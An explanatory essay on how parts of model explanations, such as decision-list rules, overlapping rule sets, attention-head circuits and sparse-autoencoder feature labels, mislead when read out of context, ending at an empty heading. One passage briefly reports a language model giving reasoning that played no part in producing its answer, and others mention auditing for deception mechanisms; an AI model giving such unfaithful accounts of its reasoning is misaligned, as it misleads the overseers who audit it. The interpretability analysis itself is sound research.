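# Parts of explanations that mislead when read alone

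## How part of an explanation can depend on the rest

An explanation of an AI system describes for human readers how the system gets from its inputs to its outputs. It usually comes in parts. A simple classifier may consist of a dozen written rules, which serve as their own explanation, while researchers who study a large language model describe it one internal component at a time. People tend to use only part of an explanation, such as quoting the one rule that applies to their case or putting one component on a slide. That part misleads when its meaning depends on something they left out.

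*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) includes a short list of rules for diagnosing patients. The rules are applied in order, and the first one that matches a patient determines the diagnosis. The third rule is "if BMI ≥ 0.2 and age ≥ 60 then diabetes" (body-mass index is evidently rescaled here), and it follows one rule for lung cancer and one for depression. A 65-year-old with a BMI of 0.3 and a recorded risk of depression meets the conditions for diabetes, but the depression rule has already classified that patient. Someone who sees only the diabetes rule, even quoted accurately, will wrongly expect the model to output diabetes.

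A *fragment* is one part of an explanation, shown or quoted without the rest. Its *standalone reading* is what it appears to mean to a person who sees nothing else. *Auditors*, the people or AI systems that inspect a model to judge whether it behaves as it should, are among those most exposed to fragments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, suggests that human experts review a random sample, say 5%, of the explanations that automated tools produce, so these experts would be reading fragments.

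There are still good reasons to explain in parts. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) points out that human explanations tend to break down into simple components, and argues that machine-generated ones should too. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, list modularity among the properties that make a model interpretable. As *NeurCAM* (2024) restates their definition, a model is modular if a user can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction process independently of the other parts. Part of an explanation misleads when the reader assumes the model is modular and it isn't. A transparent model can also lack modularity, as the diagnosis list does even though every rule is visible. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) makes the more general point that a transparent model's structure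 can prevent people from interpreting its parts separately. This hardly matters for a model small enough to understand as a whole, but it matters more as the model grows.

### A measure of the error

Take all the inputs that the standalone reading covers, and find the share on which the whole explanation gives a different answer. For a rule, let C be the set of inputs that satisfy its stated condition, y the outcome it names, and E(x) the outcome that the whole explanation gives for input x. The *misreading share* is then

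m = (number of inputs x in C with E(x) ≠ y) ÷ (number of inputs in C)

Suppose 1,000 patients on file are 60 or older with a BMI of at least 0.2. If the lung-cancer rule classifies 150 of them and the depression rule another 250, the diabetes rule classifies the remaining 600. Its misreading share is then 400 of the 1,000, or 40%.

The share depends on both the rule and the population. It would be higher in a clinic full of smokers with respiratory illness, because the lung-cancer rule would apply to more patients. The share counts only patients who get a different *answer*, so an earlier rule that also predicted diabetes would not raise it, although the reader would still be wrong about the reason. The measure also leaves out mistakes about inputs that the fragment does not cover. A reader who thinks this rule is the only route to a diabetes diagnosis will be wrong about some younger patients,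 for whom later lines of the list also predict diabetes.

Lakkaraju and colleagues define a concept similar to the misreading share. The *cover* of a rule is the set of patients in the data who satisfy its condition, and its *incorrect-cover* is the subset whose true diagnosis differs from the one the rule names. Incorrect-cover compares a rule with the patients' actual illnesses, whereas the misreading share compares it with the model's output. If earlier rules misdiagnose half of the patients whom the diabetes rule covers, the diabetes rule may be right about every covered patient's illness and still mislead its reader about the model's output for half of them.

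### False and incomplete explanations

Some explanations are false as a whole. Barez and colleagues mention the case of a language model that has memorised an answer and, when a user asks for its reasons, gives reasoning that played no part in producing the answer. Reading more of that explanation does not help, because the rest is false too.

Some explanations are accurate but incomplete. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), fifteen internal features that the researchers had interpreted accounted for 30.7% of the variance in a model's internal state at one point in the text, compared with 99.7% for the full set of features. All fifteen interpretations may be correct, but nobody has yet worked out the rest, so no display could add what is missing. Barez and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (whether an explanation identifies the components that really cause a behaviour) from completeness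 (how much of the behaviour those components account for).

Misreading a part of an explanation for lack of context presupposes that the whole explanation is available and roughly true. Correcting the misreading therefore takes less work than new research, because the missing context already exists and somebody only has to show it. In practice, this problem can be hard to separate from incompleteness. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. An honest report would include the 30% figure. An auditor who sees the finding without it has a misleading part of an explanation that was already incomplete.

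### Four kinds of dependence

Part of an explanation can depend on the rest because the order of the parts matters, one part takes precedence over another, components interact, or one concept is split between several features.

| Kind of dependence | Fragment | What the rest of the explanation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "If BMI ≥ 0.2 and age ≥ 60 then diabetes", third in a list | Two earlier rules have already classified some of these patients |
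| Precedence | "If smoker, BMI ≥ 0.2 and age ≥ 60 then diabetes", in an unordered set | A lung-cancer rule matches some of the same patients, and a tie-breaking method picks the winner |
| Interaction between components | "This component continues repeated sequences" | It can do so only with information from an earlier component |
| Division of a concept between features | "This feature detects words that start with S" | It is inactive on "short", where a more specific feature carries the information |

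The precedence example also comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues, who prefer unordered sets of rules to lists. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness can match both the diabetes rule and the lung-cancer rule. In their experiments, the rule with the higher F1 score on the training data takes precedence. This score combines how often a rule is right with how many of the relevant cases it catches. The printed rules do not include these scores, so even a reader who sees both rules cannot tell which one takes precedence.

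The other two examples come from language models and need some account of the machinery.

### Activations, attention heads and circuits

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. On the way it computes long lists of numbers, its *activations*: at every layer, one list for each token. In the usual design, the transformer, these lists work as a running total. Barez and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as a sum, which in simplified form reads

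new total = old total + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mix of their information. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the list at each position separately.

Each component computes its term from the total left by the earlier components, so changing an early term changes the later ones too. We can still write the final total as a sum with one term for each component, but the plus signs make the components look independent.

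Researchers test what a component does by *ablation*. They remove its output, or replace it with zeros, its average or its value on some other text, and see how the model's prediction changes. A *circuit* is a subset of the components, and the connections between them, that researchers credit with a particular task based on such evidence. This evidence can mislead because later components sometimes make up for the missing one (self-repair). Circuits are also rarely complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

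One small circuit continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a two-layer model made up only of attention heads, an early head called the previous-token head writes information about each token onto the next position, so the position of C holds a trace of B. When the model reaches the second B, a later head called the induction head attends strongly to the position with that trace and retrieves C from it. "Continues repeated sequences" is a fair description of the induction head, and ablation experiments support it. But without the previous-token head, there is no trace to match, and the induction head no longer does what a reader of that description would expect.

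Claims about a component's effect are often numerical, such as "removing this head halves the model's confidence in C". The effect may change when other components change, so anyone applying the misreading share to such a claim must first decide how large a change in the effect counts as a different answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

The single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret one by one. A given unit often responds strongly to several unrelated things, perhaps because models store more concepts than they have units and let the concepts overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to pull the overlapping concepts apart. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write its two steps in this way, here with the most common choice of function, ReLU:

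f = ReLU(W_enc · a + b_enc)

â = W_dec · f + b_dec

The *encoder*, in the upper line, multiplies the activation a by a table of learned weights, W_enc, adds a learned offset, b_enc, and sets every negative value to zero (the ReLU step). The result, f, is a much longer list than a, with one entry for each *SAE feature* (Chanin and colleagues call them latents). A feature is active when its entry is above zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation. Each feature has a fixed direction, one column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its entry in f, then adds up the results and the offset b_dec. The rebuilt activation, â, should be close to a.

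Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model of the time. Training minimised the average, over many activations, of

‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ · ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and the sum runs over all features. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. An inactive feature costs nothing, and an active one costs more the more strongly it is active, at a price that λ sets. It pays to activate a feature only where the gain in reconstruction exceeds the cost, so most features sit at zero most of the time. The length ‖dᵢ‖ closes a loophole: without it, training could shrink all the entries in f and lengthen the directions to match, for a lower penalty and the same reconstruction. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features. In each of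 the three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

This formula has no term for human concepts. The penalty falls when one active feature can replace two, and Chanin and colleagues attribute the gap at "short" to this reduction, an effect they call absorption.

SAE features can also interact. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of features on the model's behaviour add up, as the features' contributions do in the decoder. For each prompt in their main experiments, they took the 16 most active features, kept or removed them in 384 random combinations, and recorded how the model responded. They used 256 of the combinations to fit a formula that sums one fixed effect per feature, then checked it on the other 128.

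The sum's median error was above zero in all 57 settings of model, layer and task, but it was often small. For subject–verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, the sum left about 2% of the variation unexplained. Sums did much worse when Ma and colleagues combined features to steer a model on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings of combinations was 0.59, and it rose to 0.78 when the formula included an effect for each pair of features. Even these figures may overstate how reliable a feature's effect is when read alone, because the formula's fixed effects are averages over many combinations, whereas a reader usually sees the result of one ablation with everything else in place.

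### How a feature gets its label

Training produces millions of features without names, so language models name most of them. In the standard procedure that Barez and colleagues describe, a language model reads a sample of texts on which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, the *feature label*. A second model uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. As another check, Templeton and colleagues had the model Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activates a feature matches its description.

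That rating tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Someone who sees only the label "Golden Gate Bridge" tends to assume the converse, that the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up. An auditor who finds the feature inactive may then conclude that the model is not representing the bridge. For a label, the misreading share is therefore the fraction of texts containing the concept on which the feature is inactive. A feature can earn a 3 on every text that activates it and still have a high misreading share. The prediction score can reveal this if the new texts happen to include some where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

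*SAGE* (2025) finds two further weaknesses in labels that a model writes in a single pass. They are often not tested on new text, and they fail to account for features that respond to several distinct patterns. Even a good label does not show what the model does with the concept. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking, but they warn against concluding too much from this, because a model may represent the concept of lying without lying.

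Labels also don't reliably distinguish neighbouring features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines five features from one SAE, all described as related to coffee. For each feature, the researchers chose ten words that should activate it according to its description, then compared the responses. The descriptions poorly predicted which feature would respond to which words. An auditor who switched off one of the five and assumed that this had removed coffee from the model would have overlooked the other four.

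## Decision-list rules that depend on earlier rules

A *decision list* is an ordered list of if-then-else rules in which the first rule that matches an input decides the output. The medical list with the diabetes rule in third place is one. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced the form and defined it as a sequence of pairs

(c₁, y₁), (c₂, y₂), …, (cᵣ, yᵣ)

where each c is a condition and each y an outcome. The last condition is always true, so every input matches at least one pair. For an input x, the output is the yᵢ with the smallest i such that x satisfies cᵢ. Rivest's conditions combine yes-or-no attributes and the outcomes are 0 and 1, while later versions also allow thresholds such as age ≥ 60, more than two outcomes, or probabilities. Rivest suggests thinking of a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first.

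The dependence between rules comes from the words "smallest i". Rule i decides an input only if the input satisfies cᵢ and none of the conditions before it. The *effective condition* of a rule is the full condition under which it decides the output, given all the other rules. For rule i of a decision list it is

cᵢ and not c₁ and not c₂ and … and not cᵢ₋₁

Only cᵢ is printed on the rule's own line. The word "else" stands for everything after it.

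The effective condition of a rule depends only on that rule and the ones above it. The first rule can therefore be read correctly on its own, and so can any unbroken excerpt that starts at the top, because a patient who matches a rule in the excerpt gets the same answer from the whole list. An excerpt can mislead only if it omits a rule that comes before one it includes.

### The medical list in full

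Lakkaraju and colleagues' list has seven lines. The right-hand column below gives each rule's length by their measure, which counts the rule's own conditions and those of every rule above it.

| Line | Rule as printed | Conditions on the line | Conditions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Respiratory illness, smoker, age ≥ 50: lung cancer | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Risk of depression: depression | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | BMI ≥ 0.2, age ≥ 60: diabetes | 2 | 6 |
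| 4 | Headaches, dizziness: depression | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | Doctor visits ≥ 0.3: diabetes | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | Disposition to tiredness: depression | 1 | 10 |
| 7 | Everyone else: diabetes | 0 | 10 |

In full, rule 3 outputs diabetes if a patient has a BMI of at least 0.2, is 60 or older, has no recorded risk of depression, and does not meet all three conditions for lung cancer. Failing any one of the lung-cancer conditions is enough to meet the last requirement, so the hidden part of rule 3 contains an "or" as well as several "nots". Since patients who are 60 or older are also over 50, that requirement reduces to not being a smoker with a respiratory illness.

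Neither of the first two rules predicts diabetes, so every patient they classify who also meets rule 3's condition adds to rule 3's misreading share. Rule 4, by contrast, makes the same prediction as rule 2. Some patients with headaches and dizziness also have a recorded risk of depression, so rule 2 has already classified them as depressed. A reader who sees only rule 4 will also expect them to be classified as depressed, but will think rule 4 is the reason.

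Describing everyone to whom the list assigns a disease is harder than reading one rule. There are three routes to depression:

- a recorded risk of depression, without the lung-cancer combination;
- headaches and dizziness, without the lung-cancer combination and without the BMI and age of rule 3;
- a disposition to tiredness and few doctor visits, again without either of those combinations.

Joining the three printed depression rules with "or" gives a description that includes a 65-year-old with headaches, dizziness and a BMI of 0.3, whom the list may well classify as diabetic.

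### How learning algorithms create the dependence

The usual algorithms for learning decision lists tend to produce overlapping rules whose order matters, although a programmer could write a list whose rules never overlap. CN2, a classic program for learning these lists, searches for a good rule, adds it to the end of the list, deletes every example the rule covers from the training data, and repeats the process on the rest. It therefore fits each new rule only to the examples that no earlier rule covers.

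Clark and Boswell (1991), in *Rule Induction with CN2*, illustrate this dependence with a list that begins "if feathers then bird, else if two legs then human". The second rule works well after the first has removed the birds, but it is false by itself because birds also have two legs. They add that experts usually have to validate learned rules before anyone uses them, and that a rule far down a long list is hard to judge.

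A rule's accuracy is just as unreliable out of context. *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules* (Segal and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of two rules that each cover half of the examples and are each right 80% of the time. If the rules share no examples, together they cover everything and are still 80% accurate. Now suppose they share 40% of all examples. The first rule in the list decides its whole half, which leaves the second rule only 10% of the examples. The second rule is wrong on 20% of its half, or 10% of all examples, and in the worst case those are the ones it is left with. It is then wrong every time it decides, despite being 80% accurate on its own, and the list is 67% accurate on the examples it covers.

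Segal and Etzioni's remedy is to build lists from *homogeneous* rules. A rule is homogeneous if adding conditions never changes its accuracy, so it is right equally often in every subgroup it covers, whatever its place in the list. They prove that every decision list can be converted into an equivalent list of homogeneous rules by repeatedly splitting the original rules, though this makes the list longer. Homogeneity also helps someone who reads only part of a list, because two homogeneous rules cannot overlap if they predict different outcomes and each is right more than half the time. If any examples matched both rules, a majority of them would have to have one outcome and a majority the other, which is impossible. The order of such rules therefore cannot change an answer. In practice the guarantee is looser, because Segal and Etzioni's program has to estimate homogeneity from limited data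 with a statistical test.

### The user study

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested how well people read a decision list when they can see all of it. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, all familiar with "and", "or" and if-then-else logic. Each student saw only one model, and all the models were learned from the same medical records. Some students saw an unordered set of rules produced by the researchers' own method, and the others saw a decision list produced by an existing method, Bayesian Decision Lists.

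Every student answered twelve questions. Ten were true-or-false and gave a few attributes of an imaginary patient, then asked whether one could be "absolutely sure" the patient had a certain disease. The other two asked for a short paragraph, based on the rules, describing the patients with a given disease. Two evaluators marked each paragraph right or wrong.

| Measure | Unordered set | Decision list |
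|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Guessing gets half of the true-or-false questions right, so the 82% overstates how often students knew the answer. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer to about 64% of the questions on the list, compared with 94% on the set.

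The most common mistake among students given the decision list was to ignore that a later rule applies only when the earlier ones don't. Some also brought in other diseases, writing for example that a patient without a lung-cancer diagnosis probably has depression. Students in both groups sometimes explained only one of several rules for a disease, and those given the unordered set sometimes left out a condition. Most students in both groups described a disease as a collection of separate conditions, which is correct only for the set. Those with the list did this even though the complete list was on the screen, so showing people the rest of an explanation is evidently not enough to make them use it.

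*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) advises against negated conditions in rules because they take more effort to process and because people may later forget that a condition was negated. A decision list doesn't print the negations of earlier rules, so readers have to work them out.

### How much weight the study can bear

The gap in correct descriptions is 64 percentage points, with a standard error of 6 points on each figure, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the order of the rules.

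The two groups read models that differed in more than the order of their rules. On the medical data, the list had 11 rules and none for two rare blood cancers, while the set had 12 rules and covered all six diseases. The method that produced the set also penalises long rules and overlapping ones. A cleaner experiment would show the same model as both a list and a set.

The marking may also have favoured the set. A correct answer had to explain all the rules for a disease and respect their logical structure, which for the list includes the negations. The published guidelines do not mention the tie-breaking method that an unordered set needs when rules with different outcomes match the same patient (negative overlap), although the sets needed tie-breaking or a default answer for 14% to 22% of cases across the three datasets in the paper. Students with the list failed if they overlooked what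 happens when rules overlap, but it seems that students with the set could overlook this and still get full marks.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also dropped the descriptions on which the two evaluators disagreed. The evaluators agreed on 89.36% of the students' 94 descriptions, so 10 were dropped. These cannot explain the result, because even if all 10 were correct descriptions of the list, accuracy for the list would rise only to about 35%, assuming the groups were about equal in size. The times are less reliable because they include only correct descriptions. With groups of equal size, the figure of 397 seconds would be based on about seven descriptions.

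The study used one dataset and one class of students. Doctors might do better with a medical list, since they know to consider lung cancer before diabetes when a smoker has a respiratory illness. They might do worse if the hidden negations contradict what they expect.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites the result alongside earlier experiments on how to display rules, which had conflicting results. In one, people who had to simulate investment strategies did better with trees than with a hierarchical table. In another, people who had to find the conditions for an action did better with structured if-then-else text than with trees or tables. A third compared tables, trees and lists, and people did best with tables. The best format probably depends on the task, and none of the three experiments compared an ordered list with an unordered set. *Truly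 Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) still leaves to future work a user study of whether experts understand rules better when the rules have no explicit or implicit order.

There is good evidence that readers drop the negations, since the students did so in their own paragraphs. The 81% and 17% come from a single measurement, and other factors explain some of the difference between them.

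### Plausible fragments

People can find a rule convincing without understanding it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. The Stanford study was about comprehension, whereas Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the plausibility of rules shown outside any model.

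In five experiments, 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada compared learned rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The rules came in 158 pairs, typically a short one and a long one. The workers rated which rule in a pair seemed more plausible on a five-point scale, and were told that they did not have to check whether the rules were true. They gave 2,958 judgments in total. They showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four domains they somewhat preferred the longer ones.

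A judgment of this kind ignores where a rule stands in a list. Many people would probably find "If two legs then human" plausible, and they would have no reason to ask about feathers. An expert who reviews learned rules one at a time and marks the odd ones does much the same as these workers, and will miss a rule that looks sensible but almost never decides a case.

The experiments also have some bearing on whether to print effective conditions in full. Designers of rule learners commonly assume that people want short rules, but Fürnkranz and colleagues found no sign of this preference. However, their longer rules mostly added characteristics, such as the colour of a mushroom's veil. Printing a decision-list rule in full adds exclusions instead, and readers may be less patient with those.

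### Why the reason for a decision can be hard to compute

A patient diagnosed by a decision list may want to know which facts about them led to the diagnosis. Quoting only the rule that matched can mislead them, because that rule can contain too few facts or too many.

Logicians have a precise version of the question. A *sufficient reason* for an output is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. It is minimal if no fact can be left out. In symbols, for a list L, an input v and a set S of its features, S is sufficient if

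for every x that agrees with v on all features in S, L(x) = L(v)

For a 65-year-old non-smoker with a BMI of 0.3 and no recorded risk of depression, rule 3 of the medical list predicts diabetes. Age and BMI alone do not guarantee that output, because an earlier rule could apply first. A minimal sufficient reason consists of age, BMI, not smoking, and no risk of depression. Quoting only rule 3 to the patient leaves out the last two.

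*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives an example of the opposite error. Its example list has eight lines and outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or when x₃ and x₄ are both 1. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the rule that matches has four conditions, one for each variable, but x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are enough to guarantee the output. Someone who reads only the matching rule will think that x₁ and x₂ mattered too.

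Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that there is no quick general method for finding minimal sufficient reasons unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They start with the simpler question of whether a given list ever produces a given output. Suppose we have a logic puzzle made of constraints such as "a or b must be true". We turn each constraint into a rule that outputs "no" for inputs that violate it, here "if a is false and b is false then no", and end the list with "else yes". An input gets "yes" only if it satisfies every constraint, so some input gets "yes" exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether such puzzles have solutions is the satisfiability problem (SAT), the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Determining whether the last line of a list ever applies can therefore be as hard as solving SAT.

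Checking a proposed reason raises the same difficulty, because it means ruling out every combination of the remaining facts that would send the input to a rule with a different outcome. With 30 yes-or-no facts left open, there are about a billion combinations. Clever search can usually skip most of them, but researchers don't expect it to do so in every case.

This result counts less against lists because Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show that minimal reasons are also hard to compute for unordered rule sets, though not for decision trees. However, it is easy to tell whether an unordered set ever produces a given output, so unordered sets do have an advantage over lists on that simpler question.

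The hardness also causes little trouble in practice. The same paper reports tests on 360 decision lists of between 6 and 2,055 rules, which CN2 had learned from 72 datasets. A SAT solver (a program that searches for solutions to such puzzles) found all the minimal reasons for every example in the data, within a limit of half an hour per list on a laptop. Most examples had only one. People who have the printed list and no solver still face the difficulty, and they are the usual readers of a list chosen because it was easy to read.

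### The case for lists

One reason to use decision lists despite this is that exactly one rule decides each case. As Clark and Boswell point out, two rules in a list can never clash, so a list needs no extra method for settling conflicts. The list contains everything that determines the output, so a reader who starts at the top and works down will always get the model's answer.

Lists are also compact. In Clark and Boswell's tests on twelve datasets, the unordered rule sets were about twice as large as the ordered lists, though 2 percentage points more accurate on average. In the medical example, the list contains 10 printed conditions and the unordered set contains 18.

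Rivest proved that decision lists with at most k conditions per rule can express every function that an "or" of k-condition "ands" can express, every function that an "and" of k-condition "ors" can express, and some that neither can. For example, the list "if x₁ then 0, else if x₂ then 1, else if x₃ then 1, else 0" outputs 1 when x₂ or x₃ holds, unless x₁ does. No plain "or" or plain "and" of single conditions can express this function. The list needs only one condition per line because the first line supplies the exception for the next two, but this also makes those two lines misleading when read alone. If all eight combinations of the variables are equally common, "if x₂ then 1" read alone is wrong in half the cases where x₂ holds.

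Some restricted kinds of decision list keep some of the brevity of ordered rules but mislead less when a rule is read alone. *Directional Decision Lists* (Goessling and Kang, 2015) studies lists for two-way classification in which all the rules predict the same outcome and only the final "else" predicts the other. The order of these rules doesn't affect the predicted class, because any match gives the same answer. It still matters to anyone who reads a rule as a statement about a group of people. In the paper's application to Titanic passengers, the first three indicators of death were being an adult male, travelling in third class, and being an adult in second class. The first rule already covers adult men, so the third applies only to women in second class, and it only has to pick out people who were likelier to have died than the remaining passengers.

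In a *falling rule list* (Wang and Rudin, 2014), the estimated probability of the outcome must decrease from each rule to the next. The people at highest risk are at the top, and doctors can read as far down as they need to. One list in the paper estimates the risk that a breast tumour is malignant, using data on 961 patients. Its first rule covers patients aged 60 or over whose tumour has an irregular shape, and gives a risk of 85%. The fourth rule's only condition is an irregular shape, and it gives a risk of 63%.

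The published counts indicate how far that fourth rule would mislead someone who saw it alone. The first rule decides the cases of 230 patients with an irregularly shaped tumour, and the fourth decides 153, so earlier rules decide at least 60% of all the cases that match the fourth rule. Every patient with an irregularly shaped tumour who reaches the fourth rule is under 60, but the rule's own line doesn't show this. Across all patients with an irregularly shaped tumour, the list assigns an average risk of about 77%.

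In a falling list, the risks decrease from top to bottom, so a patient who matches a rule gets either the risk on that line or a higher one from an earlier rule. "Irregular shape: 63%" is too low for most of the patients it seems to describe, but it is correct as a minimum, and a doctor who knows that the list is a falling one can use it that way. A rule in an ordinary decision list doesn't provide a minimum, because an earlier rule can change the answer to anything.

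Wang and Rudin found that the restriction sometimes reduced accuracy, generally not by much. Goessling and Kang found that a simple search that adds the best available rule at each step often failed to produce a falling list of the length they wanted, because it can run out of rules whose probabilities fit.

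## Unordered rules that overlap

A *decision set* is an unordered collection of if-then rules, with a tie-breaking method and a default outcome for inputs that no rule covers. It has no "else", so a rule doesn't depend on the rules above it failing to match, and some researchers have concluded that people can read each rule alone. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe each rule as an independent classifier that can assign its label "without regard for any other rules". Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) write in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* that "each rule may be understood independently" and that one matching rule is enough to explain a decision.

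That is true as long as all the rules that match an input give the same outcome. In Yu and colleagues' example, two of the eight items match both of two rules, but both rules predict the same class, so it makes no difference which one we quote. If the matching rules give different outcomes (negative overlap), we need something outside the rules to choose between them. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' definition, an input that matches exactly one rule gets that rule's outcome, an input that matches none gets the default, and an input that matches several goes to a tie-breaking function.

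In Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiments, these two fallbacks decided 14% to 22% of cases, but only some of those cases involved conflicting rules. On the medical data, 13% of patients matched no rule, which leaves at most about 9% for tie-breaking, and some of those ties will have been between rules that agreed. But their training method penalises overlap, and they only accepted settings that kept it below a fixed limit. Methods without such a penalty can produce far more overlap.

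### Tie-breaking as a hidden order

Many tie-breaking methods rank the rules and let the highest-ranked match decide. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, argue that this brings the order back but hides it from readers. One of their example rules gives a 35% chance of delay to flights that leave a large hub airport between 17:00 and 21:00. Another gives a 72% chance to winter flights in snow. A flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 on 20 December, in snowfall, matches both. If the snow rule ranks higher, the evening rule has an unstated exception for flights that also match a higher-ranked rule. Readers of a decision list can find such exceptions by reading upwards, but readers of a decision set need the ranking, which is not printed, and also have to work out which rules overlap.

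The same printed rules can give different answers under different tie-breaking methods. Lakkaraju and colleagues mention a majority vote as an alternative to ranking rules by F1 score. Their introduction describes a third method, which gives the default label to any case that matches rules for different outcomes. The 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness matches both a lung-cancer rule and a diabetes rule. If the default were depression, this method would diagnose depression, which neither rule mentions.

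### Finding the conflicts

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, provide a way to find every pair of rules that can conflict. They extend the idea of a rule's cover from the cases in a dataset to all possible inputs, and exclude impossible ones with a list of background facts, B. For a set of inputs X and a rule with condition L,

Cover(X, B, L) = the inputs in X that satisfy both B and L

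Two rules overlap if their covers share at least one input. The overlap is positive if the rules have the same outcome and negative if they don't.

Their running example has four rules:

| Rule | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | colour = blue, weight > 80, age > 10, size ≠ 140, salary > 0 |
| R2 | 1 | size = 140, salary > 0 |
| R3 | 1 | weight > 90, salary > 0 |
| R4 | 0 | weight < 85, size > 120 |

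According to the background facts, people have a salary if and only if they are 18 or older. The other facts are arithmetic. For example, a weight above 90 is also at least 85.

A 30-year-old with a salary of 30,000, size 130, colour blue and weight 82 meets all five conditions of R1 and both conditions of R4, so R1 predicts 1 and R4 predicts 0. The tie-breaking method picks one of these outcomes, so the other rule gives the wrong answer when read alone. Someone who reads only R1 can't see the conflict, because it arises only for weights between 80 and 85 and sizes above 120, and R1 mentions neither 85 nor 120.

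To find such pairs automatically, Siala and colleagues ask a SAT solver whether any input satisfies

B and Lᵢ and Lⱼ

where Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the conditions of two rules with different outcomes. If the solver finds an input, the rules overlap. If it proves that none exists, they can never conflict. For R3 and R4, the input would need a weight above 90 and below 85. The solver treats each condition as a separate yes-or-no variable, so it needs the background facts to know that these two can't both be true. Without them it would report a conflict that no person could produce.

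R4 is the only rule with outcome 0, so the example has three pairs to check. R4 conflicts with R1 and with R2 (a working adult of size 140 and weight 70 matches both), but not with R3. A similar way to check whether the default ever applies is to look for an input that satisfies B but none of the rules, such as a 15-year-old of size 100.

### Redundant rules and conditions

A rule is *redundant* if other rules with the same outcome cover every input it covers. Siala and colleagues mistakenly give R3 as an example. A working adult with colour green, size 130 and weight 95 matches only R3. R3 would be redundant if R1 had no colour condition.

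Single conditions, which logicians call *literals*, can be redundant too. In R1, "age > 10" is *locally redundant* because anyone with a salary is at least 18. The condition "size ≠ 140" excludes people of size 140 from R1, but it is *globally redundant* because R2 gives those with a salary the same outcome. Someone who reads only R1 will probably conclude that being size 140 counts against getting a 1, but R2 shows that it doesn't. Because R2 agrees with R1, a search for conflicts would not reveal this error.

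Deleting a redundant condition is safe only if the set has no negative overlap. A blue working adult of size 140 and weight 82 matches R2 and R4, which vote for different outcomes and tie. If we delete "size ≠ 140" from R1, this person also matches R1, and a majority vote gives outcome 1 by two votes to one.

### When one rule is reason enough

Siala and colleagues prove that if a rule matches an input and has no negative overlap with any other rule, the features in its condition are a sufficient reason for the output, meaning they guarantee it by themselves. In the example, R3 meets this test, so an adult with a salary and a weight above 90 always gets a 1. Such a rule has a misreading share of zero. A rule that fails the test also has a misreading share of zero if it wins every tie, however many conflicts it has.

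They also state that the reason is minimal if the set has no negative overlap and the rule contains no redundant conditions. Both results apply to rules in which each condition fixes a feature to one value, such as "colour = blue".

The second result also requires the default outcome to differ from the rule's. Suppose a set has the rules "if smoker and diabetic then high risk" and "if non-smoker and active then low risk", with high risk as the default. The rules never overlap, and neither has a redundant condition. But every smoker is classified as high risk, either by the first rule or by default, so smoking alone is enough to classify a diabetic smoker as high risk. Quoting the first rule would wrongly suggest that diabetes mattered.

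If we write each path through a decision tree as a rule, the rules don't overlap, because every input matches exactly one. But the rules still tend to contain conditions they don't need. In the classification trees that Siala and colleagues trained with scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, about a third of the conditions were globally redundant on average.

### How often rules overlap

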